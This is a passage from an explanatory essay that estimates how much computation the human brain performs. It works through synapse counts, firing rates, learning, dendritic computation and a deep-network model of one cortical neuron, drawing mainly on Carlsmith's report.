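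Wider floating-point numbers need many more gates. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and a 16-bit one has 11. The multiplier sizes that Goncharov and colleagues tabulate fit the formula 6n² − 8n, which gives 3,264 gates for 24 digits and 638 for 11. Floating-point addition also has to line up the two numbers before adding them and shift the result afterwards, which takes very roughly 1,000 gates for 32 bits and 400 for 16. A multiply-accumulate then takes about 4,300 or 1,100 gates, so one FLOP is worth about 2,000 gate operations at 32 bits and 550 at 16.

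These figures can be used to express Rubin's speed in gate operations. The chip has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). At 6.7 transistors per gate, that would make 50 billion gates, but the real number is lower because many of the transistors serve as memory. The table uses NVIDIA's training speeds for the three shorter formats.

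| Number format | Gates per multiply-accumulate | Rubin's operations per second | Gate operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 119 | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8-bit | 487 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 16-bit | about 1,100 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 32-bit | about 4,300 | 0.13 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The gate counts in the 4-bit and 8-bit rows are for whole numbers, while Rubin's formats are floating-point. This probably makes the 8-bit row about a quarter too low, since *INT v.s. FP* (2025) models a whole-number unit as taking 0.79 times the area of a floating-point unit of the same speed. The first three rows still agree within a factor of about two, while their operations per second differ by a factor of nine. For 4-bit inference (running a model that is already trained), NVIDIA advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, almost 400 times the chip's 32-bit speed. Switching formats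 can therefore change a forecast that compares a brain with "the FLOP/s of a chip" by a factor of several hundred.

The neuron's FLOP count also depends on whether we convert from its gate count or count the operations in a program that simulates it. One update of the neuron with 8-bit weights takes about 48,000 gate operations in a purpose-built circuit, equivalent to about 22 32-bit FLOPs. An ordinary program running the same neuron performs 1,000 multiply-accumulates, or 2,000 FLOPs. The program uses 90 times as many gate operations because it multiplies each weight, to 24 binary digits, by an input that can only be 0 or 1. The 2,000 figure is the relevant one for forecasts about general-purpose chips.

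### Common errors

A neuron with 8-bit weights needs about 320,000 transistors if it has its own circuit, but a million neurons can share one circuit. A Rubin chip, with 336 billion transistors, could therefore handle about a trillion neurons if memory is no constraint. The crudest mistake is to count each transistor as a neuron, which ignores both factors and gives 336 billion neurons per chip, four times as many as in a human brain. The two factors largely cancel, but that is a coincidence and would change with a different clock speed or update rate.

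Mixing the two ratios causes larger errors. The figure of 0.05 gates per neuron in a shared circuit already accounts for the circuit's speed, so multiplying it by 1,000 updates per second gives 50 gate operations per second, which is a million times too few. Conversely, dividing a chip's 50 billion gates by 50,000 suggests that it can imitate only a million neurons, but this assumes that each gate works only once per millisecond. Checking the units prevents both mistakes, because gates per neuron must be compared with a number of gates, and gate operations per second with a speed.

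Memory traffic is harder to account for, because FLOP/s figures leave it out by design. Carlsmith assumes that a machine has enough memory and bandwidth to run its arithmetic at full speed, and warns that these are often the bottleneck in brain modelling. *The Dimensionality Gap*, a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimates the traffic for a whole brain at 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second by multiplying 86 billion neurons by one spike per second, 7,000 synapses per neuron and 8 bytes per synaptic event. This is 1,400 times the bandwidth of an H100, an older NVIDIA chip, and the preprint treats the gap as a barrier that scaling will not overcome.

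That conclusion is too strong, because a simulation can use many chips. Four of NVIDIA's current racks, with 72 Rubin chips each, have more than enough bandwidth on paper. The preprint also estimates that reading from scattered addresses achieves only 1 to 10 per cent of the advertised speed, which raises the number to between 35 and 350 racks. Storage alone would take more than 100 racks at four bytes per synapse. Eugene Izhikevich ran into the storage limit in a brain simulation that Carlsmith describes. The synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. This works for connections that a program can generate from a rule, but learned weights have to be stored.

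## Estimating the whole brain from its synapses

The cheapest way to imitate a single neuron was to do nothing until a spike reached one of its synapses, and then add one weight to a running total. The commonest estimates of the whole brain's computing power apply this idea to every synapse at once. They count synaptic events and multiply by a cost for each:

operations per second = synapses × average firing rate × operations per synaptic event

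Carlsmith uses a range for each factor, because none of them has an agreed value.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The number of FLOP per synaptic event accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between the low and high totals, as much as the number of synapses and the firing rate combined. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per event) gives roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

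Dividing these totals by 86 billion neurons gives the throughput ratios. At the low end, each neuron receives about 120 synaptic events per second. If each event takes one 8-bit addition, or about 90 gate operations, the ratio is around 10,000 gate operations per second per neuron. At the high end, the total comes to 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. An 8-bit operation takes about 240 gate operations on average, half as many as a multiply-accumulate, so the ratio is nearly 300 million.

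### How often neurons fire

In slices of human cortex, one type of neuron reached an average of 338 spikes per second. But rates recorded in living brains are mostly between 0.01 and 10, and the formula uses the average over all neurons, including those that hardly ever fire.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated this average firing rate for the human cortex from its energy supply. Brain scans show that the cortex at rest uses enough glucose to make 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per minute. About half of this powers the pumps that move sodium and potassium ions back across cell membranes. The pumps use 1.3 × 10²¹ molecules per minute just to maintain the resting voltages of neurons and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes. Each spike requires the pumps to use about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, so the cortex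 has enough energy for 3 billion spikes per second. Divided among 19 billion cortical neurons, that is 0.16 spikes per second each, or one every six seconds.

Several of these inputs are uncertain, so Lennie repeated the calculation with all of them set to fairly extreme values that favour a high rate. The answer rose only to 0.94 spikes per second. On his main estimate, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Some early estimates of the brain's computing power assumed 100 spikes per second. Lennie calculates that at that rate the cortex would use 79 times its normal energy, or about seven times what the whole body uses.

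Direct recordings tend to give higher average firing rates, partly because experimenters find neurons by detecting their spikes and so miss the quiet ones. Lennie's group recorded an average of 3 spikes per second from 230 visual neurons in lightly anaesthetised macaques, but he thought such samples probably heavily over-represented active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

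The energy method covers only the cortex, which holds about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and may fire at a different rate. Carlsmith notes that most cerebellar neurons seem to have comparatively few synapses, so an error in their firing rate would affect the whole-brain estimate less than one might expect from their number.

*Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, concludes from Lennie's work that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second. The group's best guess, based on several kinds of evidence, is 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith narrows this to 0.1 to 1, though the experts he interviewed tended to use 1 to 10. A rate of 10 would raise the top of his range to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but Lennie's estimate would have to be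 off by a factor of 10 to 100.

The energy budget also forces a trade-off between synapse count and firing rate. Lennie assumes 17,500 synapses per neuron, which is more than most estimates, and more than half of the pumping energy for a spike is used at the synapses that receive it. Halving the number of synapses would cut the energy per spike by nearly 30 per cent, so neurons could fire 40 per cent more often and the rate of synaptic events would fall by only 30 per cent. The product of synapse count and firing rate is therefore better known than either factor alone. Lennie's figures imply about 5 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second in the cortex, or 3 × 10¹⁴ at the rate of 0.94 spikes per second, so Carlsmith's upper figure of 10¹⁵ for the whole brain seems high.

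### What one synaptic event costs

The lowest estimate in Carlsmith's range is one operation per spike, which adds the synaptic weight to a number representing the receiving cell's voltage. Each connection in an artificial neural network takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, because its units pass on a graded number, often compared to a firing rate. But a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so this comparison suggests fewer than two operations per spike.

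Real synapses are less reliable than this model assumes. The probability that a spike releases the chemical signal ranges from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others. A program can imitate this by drawing a random number and comparing it with the probability, which Christiano expected to add little computation. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that it is still an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

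The main argument for a higher estimate is that a spike's effect on the receiving cell rises and then fades over some milliseconds, because the channels it opens take time to close. A single addition represents this as an instant jump. In 2010, Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs circuits modelled on biology, estimated that reproducing a 20-millisecond response would take at least 40 FLOP. That would allow two operations in each of 20 one-millisecond steps, though Carlsmith was not sure how Sarpeshkar arrived at the figure.

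The shape of a synapse's response over time can matter, since it affects whether two inputs add up to a spike. But if many synapses on a cell have responses of the same shape, a program doesn't have to compute each one separately. It can add their weights to one total and calculate how that total rises and fades, which takes a few operations per cell at each time step, however many synapses there are. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought that a model could summarise the response's shape easily or leave it out. This method doesn't work for receptors whose response depends on the local voltage in the dendrite, and these receptors are among the main reasons to expect more computation inside the neuron.

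Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for other complications. He did not derive it from a model that needs 100 operations.

### Events or time steps

All of these figures assume that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, the lower total equals the top of Carlsmith's range. This method requires 1,000 times as many updates as counting only spike arrivals if each synapse receives one spike per second, and 10,000 times as many if it receives one every ten seconds.

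Whether the extra updates are necessary depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. If the weight stays the same, there is nothing to compute. If some quantity at the synapse fades at a steady rate, the program can wait for the next spike and use an exponential function to calculate how much has faded in total. This takes perhaps ten FLOP, far fewer than thousands of updates would take. But if the quantity depends on something that keeps changing, such as the voltage of the receiving cell, the program may have to update it step by step.

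The two methods can be combined. A 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM updated every neuron at each time step but updated synapses only when spikes arrived. This avoids most of the computation, because the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of whole brain emulation, the source of the figure of 10⁴³, counted time steps throughout, as did Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large-scale brain simulations.

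Carlsmith counts only synaptic events, and he acknowledges that this choice strongly affects his estimate. It is reasonable for estimating the computation that the brain's tasks require, because an update that changes nothing contributes nothing to a task. An actual machine might need more, because standard neural-network programs often multiply by zero. A chip's advertised FLOP/s would then have to cover the idle synapses as well, unless the hardware or software can skip them.

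### Learning

A brain needs to change its synaptic weights to learn new tasks, so a complete estimate has to include the computation those changes require. In the simplest models, known as Hebbian, a synapse becomes stronger or weaker depending on recent spikes in the two neurons it joins, sometimes combined with a reward signal. Such a rule takes about 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Sarpeshkar budgets at least 10 FLOP per synaptic event for learning.

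The usual training method for artificial networks leads to a similar estimate. It passes information backwards through the network to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. This takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, so learning roughly doubles the total. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything comparable. More elaborate methods, which also use the curvature of the error, need far more computation as networks grow, but Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses them.

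A synapse may also need more than one number to describe it. In a model by Benna and Fusi (2016), each synapse has several linked variables, some fast and some slow, which help a network learn new things without overwriting old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this model needs 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single number per synapse. When Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) added 30 variables per synapse to an artificial network, it took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

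Many slower changes happen too rarely to add much to the total. In adult mice, 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines disappeared over two weeks, and a similar share formed. If 5 per cent of 10¹⁵ human synapses were replaced every two weeks, that would be about 40 million replacements per second. Even at 10,000 FLOP each, they would require 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or 4 per cent of Carlsmith's lowest total. This argument doesn't cover fast forms of learning, some of which depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. Rare changes can also depend on chemical processes that a simulation would have to update constantly.

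Carlsmith also argues from energy use. If more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, and learning takes a similar number of FLOP per unit of energy, then including learning would less than double the total. However, Carlsmith seems to count the energy for spikes twice. Lennie attributes 28 per cent of the energy to the resting voltages of neurons and 13 per cent to spikes, which makes 41 per cent, and Carlsmith then adds the 13 per cent again. Correcting this raises the limit from a factor of two to about 2.4, which barely affects the conclusion. The bigger weakness is the assumption that energy use shows how much computation is needed, because a chemical process that uses little energy can still take many FLOP to simulate.

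Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were sympathetic to a budget of 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, and he adopted 100 as his upper figure. Others disagreed. Konrad Kording argued that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Eric Jonas had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate, but he does not treat ignorance of how the brain learns as evidence in itself for a high number.

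### Signals outside the synapse

Neurons also affect one another in ways that the formula omits. Some clearly matter to behaviour, but that doesn't settle how much computation they add. Carlsmith expects a signal to add little if it is slow, rare or spread over many cells, because a program can update it infrequently or use one value for a whole group.

Neuromodulators, chemicals that change the activity of whole groups of neurons, often fit this description. One important class, the neuropeptides, diffuses through the space between cells and acts slowly. Leng and Ludwig (2008) estimated that each of a neuron's axon endings may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that such widespread signals may be very important to what a model does but would add little to the computation needed to run it.

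Glia are harder to dismiss. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes add up evidence that the animal's current behaviour is failing and then trigger a change. The human brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if simulating each took as much computation as simulating a neuron, they would at most double the total. Zhu and colleagues (2012) also estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. But a single human astrocyte may influence some two million synapses, so simulating one could take far more computation than simulating an average neuron.

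Gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between neurons, are a problem for the argument from numbers. They are much rarer than chemical synapses, but they pass current continuously, so a program may have to update them at every time step. At 1,000 updates per second, one gap junction needs as many updates as 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. An average of one gap junction per neuron would add almost 10¹⁴ updates per second, as many as the synaptic events in the middle of Carlsmith's range. Larson thought that gap junctions could also produce complicated, nearly chaotic activity. Carlsmith's best guess is still that they add little, mainly because the experts he consulted treated them as minor.

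He shows the same deference in his conclusion about all these signals, taking most computational neuroscientists' focus on spikes and synapses as evidence that the other mechanisms are secondary. He allows that this focus may reflect old assumptions or what experimenters can measure. Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in crustaceans, told him that neuroscientists separate fast from slow processes partly for convenience, and that the two interact in a real nervous system. If a simulation had to update the slow variables as often as the fast ones, their slowness would no longer reduce the computation required.

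### Carlsmith's range and his probabilities

Carlsmith estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the synaptic response and the same range for the decision to fire. His range for learning has the same upper end but starts somewhat below 10¹³. The ranges are similar because he began with one FLOP per synaptic event, judged that a factor of 10 to 100 would cover complications, and rounded heavily, not because separate lines of evidence converged. Adding the three ranges would give about 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he considers that more precise than the inputs justify.

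The range covers several models that he finds plausibly adequate. It is also not a confidence interval, and he states his probabilities separately. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software. He sees less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is required. His median estimate for the model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse is about 10¹⁵. These probabilities still allow a substantial chance that the requirement is far above 10¹⁵.

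He finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. One argument for lower numbers is that many neurons seem to carry the same information. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of several thousand neurons. If ten variables could also reproduce what the network does, a simulation might not need every neuron, let alone every synapse. But laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, and their brain activity may be more varied in ordinary life.

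### Earlier figures and why they agree

Carlsmith collected older whole-brain estimates, most of which multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the chip designer Carver Mead, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil all used this method. Kurzweil's 2005 estimate and Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate also assume more computation per synaptic event.

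Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, rejected the formula in a 2015 blog post because it ignores processing in the dendrites and other parts of the cell. He compared each neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network common in image recognition. Sandberg and Bostrom instead listed the computing resources needed to simulate the brain at different levels of detail. The products in brackets are recalculated from each estimate's own inputs.

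| Estimate | Assumptions | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 spikes per second | 10¹⁶ |
| Mead (1990) | 10¹⁶ synapses, 10 spikes per second | 10¹⁶ (product: 10¹⁷) |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 100 spikes per second, 5 bits per signal | 10¹⁷ (product: 2.5 × 10¹⁷) |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹⁴ synapses, 200 calculations per second each | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil (2005), upper bound | about 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second, 1,000 calculations each | 10¹⁹ |
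| Sarpeshkar (2010), lower bound | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 5 spikes per second, 50 FLOP per event | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Dettmers (2015) | each neuron resembles a convolutional network | 10²¹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| | individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| | chemical reactions in cells (the metabolome) | 10²⁵ |
| | states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| | random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

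The estimates in the table count different kinds of operations. Merkle counted synaptic operations, Bostrom converted bits to operations, and Sarpeshkar counted FLOP. A 1996 estimate by Robert Freitas shows how much the unit can matter. He calculated 10¹⁴ bits per second, divided by 64 because a supercomputer stores each number in 64 bits, and got about 10¹² FLOP/s. This treats one FLOP as enough for 64 synaptic events, whereas Carlsmith's least compute-intensive model needs 64 FLOP for the same number of events.

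The estimates by Merkle, Mead and Kurzweil (in 1999) are within a factor of two of one another, but this agreement doesn't confirm them, because their inputs differ widely. Kurzweil used a tenth as many synapses as Merkle and 20 times the rate, so the differences largely cancelled. His rate of 200 per second is also a maximum, since in 2005 he based the same rate on a neuron's reset time of five milliseconds. Mead's figure matches Merkle's only because of an apparent multiplication error. At one spike per second, Merkle's synapse count would give 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, Mead's 10¹⁶ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁴.

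Even if the inputs had matched, the agreement would be weak evidence that the method is right. All three authors assumed, without testing it, that one operation per synaptic event is enough. All three figures are too low if dendrites do much additional computation, and may be too high if groups of neurons are redundant. Separate evidence exists only for the number of events, not for the number of operations per event, which is the most uncertain factor in the formula. Merkle, for instance, also estimated the number of events from the energy that spikes use as they travel along axons and got 2 × 10¹⁵ per second, a fifth of his other figure.

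Dettmers avoids this shared assumption, but his estimate has other problems. He gives the brain about 10 trillion synapses, yet his averages of 25,000 per neuron in the cerebellum and 5,000 to 15,000 in the cerebrum imply nearly 2 × 10¹⁵, almost 200 times as many. He also calls his estimate a lower bound because it leaves out most of the chemistry inside the cell. That would make it a lower bound on the computation needed to simulate everything a neuron does, but the brain's tasks may not depend on all of it.

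Sandberg and Bostrom's figures differ by a factor of 10²⁸, but they don't contradict one another, because each is for emulating the brain at a different level of detail. Choosing among them requires judging which level the brain's tasks depend on. In an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation, the consensus fell somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, or between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The attendees were probably not typical of neuroscientists.

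The figure for spiking neurons, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (one exaflop), is the computing power needed for a particular kind of simulation, not a measurement of the brain. Waldrop (2012) reported the same number as Markram's estimate for a very detailed simulation. Updating 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times a second at one FLOP per update also gives an exaflop, but the programmer chooses the update rate and the number of FLOP per update. Sandberg and Bostrom's own inputs appear to be 10¹⁵ components, 1,000 steps per second and 10 FLOP per step, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. In 2018, Markram estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, or 400 billion exaflops.

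## Allowing for computation inside the neuron

The synaptic formula counts the spikes arriving at synapses, but computing whether those spikes make a neuron fire takes further work. Even a simple model of firing can take as much computation as all the synaptic events. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but a synapse may need an update only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, while a typical simulation checks each neuron for firing 1,000 times a second or more, so the two factors roughly cancel.

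### Models of the firing decision

A spike arriving at a synapse changes the voltage in the dendrite. This change spreads towards the cell body, weakening on the way and combining with changes from other synapses. The cell fires if the combined voltage near the start of the axon reaches a threshold.

The integrate-and-fire model reduces this to a single voltage. Every millisecond, the program multiplies the voltage by a number slightly below one, because charge leaks out of the cell, and adds the weights of any synapses that have just received a spike. If the voltage has reached a threshold, the cell fires and the voltage resets. Carlsmith uses Izhikevich's 2004 estimates that models of this type take 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, for each cell. For a brain of roughly 10¹¹ neurons, that makes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

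The basic integrate-and-fire model cannot reproduce some common behaviour, such as the way many cortical cells fire more slowly as a stimulus continues. Izhikevich's own model can reproduce it, using two equations and 13 FLOP per millisecond.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model also simulates the ion channels that produce the spike, tracking the voltage and how far the sodium and potassium channels have opened. The single-compartment version still gives the whole cell one voltage. It takes about 120 FLOP per 0.1-millisecond step, or 1.2 million FLOP/s per cell and about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

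These totals depend on how often the program makes the decision. Some simulations of integrate-and-fire networks need steps of a thousandth of a millisecond to get the timing between cells right, which would require 1,000 times as much computation. Chris Eliasmith, whose simulated networks recognise digits, typically uses steps of one millisecond. Christiano suggested that a program could collect inputs over many steps and then work out the whole output at once. Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 FLOP, enough for one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, only when a cell fires. At one spike per second, that would cut the model's total from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

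### What dendrites add

Single-voltage models treat dendrites as wires that carry inputs to the cell body. In real dendrites, inputs can interact before they reach the cell body, partly because of the branches' shape and electrical resistance. Many branches also contain voltage-dependent channels that let them produce local spikes. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as often during exploration.

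NMDA receptors, a type of channel found at many excitatory synapses, are an important source of these interactions. They pass much more current if the voltage around them is already high, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours are active. Several active synapses close together can raise the voltage enough to open more NMDA receptors, which raises it further and produces a local spike. The same number of inputs scattered across the cell may have much less effect. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive at different times can interact.

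In 2003, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel represented these effects with a two-layer network. Each branch adds up its own inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and the cell body then combines the results. They compared the network with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron receiving widely varied patterns of input. The two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variance in the simulated cell's response, while a one-layer network explained 82 per cent.

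Human dendrites may be able to compute XOR, which no single threshold neuron can. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon et al., 2020) describes local spikes that are largest when the input just reaches threshold and shrink as the input grows. A dendrite with this property can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. For a threshold neuron to do the same, each weight would have to reach the threshold alone while their sum fell below it, which is impossible when the threshold is positive. The result rules out the threshold neuron as a complete description of these cells, but because XOR takes only one logic gate, it does not show that imitating them takes many more gates.

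Dario Amodei, another technical adviser on Carlsmith's project, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Suppose a cell has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear function takes ten. A single-voltage model that adds every input at every step needs 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches raises the total to 1,120, because each branch adds one nonlinear function and one further addition. A tree cannot have more branch junctions than inputs, so the total can rise by a factor of at most about 11.

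This limit assumes that the program already processes every synapse at every step. If it processes a synapse only when a spike arrives, a cell with 1,000 inputs, each averaging one spike per second, needs an average of one addition per millisecond for its synapses, and the branches then account for most of the computation.

| Branches with their own nonlinear function | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ cells |
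|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 65,000 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 120 | 120,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 1,110 | 1.1 million | 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 (one per input) | 11,010 | 11 million | 10¹⁸ |

Stephen Baccus, one of the neuroscientists consulted, recalled an estimate that around five branch units would be enough. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposes counting how many local NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once without the spikes affecting one another. This count is a lower bound, because branches that interact when active together can still act separately at different times. Counting all the branches gives a higher figure.

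Dividing a neuron's inputs among branches can add almost no gates. If each branch outputs only a 1 or a 0, ten adders with 100 inputs each take at most 4,790 gates by the older design, compared with 4,970 for one adder with 1,000 inputs. Comparing each branch's count with its threshold and combining the ten outputs brings the total back up to about 5,000. Graded outputs and the slow NMDA current would take more gates. The tree argument also assumes that each nonlinear function takes little computation and that branches influence one another only through the tree. Local spikes that travel back and forth complicate this, and Shaul Druckmann, another of the neuroscientists, was sceptical of the argument.

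### A deep network for one rat neuron

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained artificial networks to predict when a neuron would fire from the spikes arriving at its synapses, and looked for one large enough to do this accurately.

They first tried the method on a simulated integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with one hidden unit, which read the previous 80 milliseconds of input, was enough to predict the neuron's spikes. Its AUC was 0.997, which means that given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, the network would score the one with the spike higher 99.7% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

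They then used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from the rat cortex, with its full dendritic tree, local calcium spikes and NMDA receptors. They distributed excitatory and inhibitory synapses evenly over the tree and activated them at random. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to predict the neuron's output, but the team eventually succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, in which each unit applies its weights to a sliding window of recent input. The network had seven layers of 128 channels, reached an AUC of 0.991 and explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage at the cell body.

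An AUC of 0.991 measures how well the network ranks moments with a spike above moments without one, not the share of spikes it predicts. The number of errors depends on where the experimenter sets the threshold. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for every one with a spike, so a network that wrongly predicts a spike in half a per cent of the silent ones produces about five false spikes for every real one.

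The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. It also reports that the network predicted well for inputs far outside the range used in training. With the NMDA receptors removed from the simulated cell, a fully connected network with one hidden layer (128 units, according to Carlsmith) was enough. The need for depth therefore came mainly from the interactions that NMDA receptors create, and much less from the cell's other channels or its shape.

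The first layer of the seven-layer network has 128 channels, each reading 35 milliseconds of input from 1,278 synapses, so the layer takes 5.7 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond. The other six layers take 3.4 million. At two FLOP each, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell, or 2 × 10²¹ for 10¹¹ cells. Some deep networks fitted to retinal cells use only about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, so estimates for the whole brain based on fitted networks range from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

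### Does one neuron equal 1,000 artificial neurons?

Seven layers of 128 units make 896 artificial neurons, and eight layers make 1,024. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* reported about 1,000 for most of the successful networks, while *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the researchers' own institute, gives 600 to 900. People soon used the figure of 1,000 in debates about brains and AI. In *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, St Jules (2021) concluded that estimates that leave out this figure probably understate the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks.

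But the number of units understates the computation in this network. An ordinary artificial neuron with 1,278 inputs has 1,278 weights, while a first-layer unit here has almost 45,000, because it has a separate weight for each synapse at each of 35 milliseconds. The network's 9.2 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond would be enough to run about 7,200 ordinary units with 1,278 inputs each. The figure of 1,000 is therefore too low for this network, though that doesn't settle whether a neuron needs one like it.

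The integrate-and-fire test suggests that the method can greatly overestimate the computation needed to simulate a neuron. The network with one hidden unit used 100 × 80, or 8,000, weights, so it takes about 16,000 FLOP per millisecond to run. Simulating the integrate-and-fire neuron directly takes at most 13 FLOP per millisecond plus one addition for each of its 100 synapses, even if the program adds every input at every step. The network therefore needs over 100 times as much computation as the direct simulation. Much of the difference arises because the simulated cell stores its recent history in its voltage, while the network rereads the last 80 milliseconds of input at every step.

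The target was also a simulation. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that the study compares one model with another because nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a real neuron. She added that real neurons might be more complex. But the brain may use only part of what the simulation can do. The random inputs were unrelated to any task, and ELSC leaves the question of which capabilities the brain uses to future work.

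The researchers also didn't test the reverse, whether a neuron can do the work of a seven-layer network. They suggested teaching a layer 5 cell to classify handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures, but Christiano was very sceptical that one cell could do it. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, tried an easier problem on a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell. The simulated cell learned to divide up to 2,000 patterns into two classes and to tell two noisy patterns apart. But they used the learning rule of the perceptron, a threshold neuron with adjustable weights, so the result doesn't show that a cell can replace a deep network. Imitating a system can take far more computation than the system itself does. For example, a supercomputer that predicts a hurricane can do many things that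 a hurricane can't.

Timothy Lillicrap of the AI company DeepMind made a similar inference about depth, suggesting to Quanta Magazine that if one neuron is like a five-layer network, a 50-layer network that classifies images might be equivalent to ten neurons. This assumes that the number of layers measures computing power and that neurons can use their computing power for any task. London, who co-wrote the study, said that the relation between depth and complexity isn't obvious. He also thought that a single very wide layer might eventually imitate the neuron, though it would probably need much more data and training time.

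The factor may also shrink when neurons work together. Imitating each cell separately means reproducing details that may average out or have no effect on other cells. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation in which changing one spike among millions completely reorganised the network's activity within half a second. If real brains are at all similar, small errors in copying a cell would soon change the exact spikes across the network, as would the brain's own noise. Brains keep working despite that noise, so their tasks probably don't require reproducing every spike to the millisecond.

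Measuring how much complex neurons help requires varying the complexity of each unit separately from the number of units. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) does this while keeping the number of synapses per unit fixed. As its title indicates, the benefit of matching connections to the layout of the sensory input depends on how complex the units are. The number of simple neurons that a complex one is worth may therefore vary between networks.

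### Cheaper copies of the same cell

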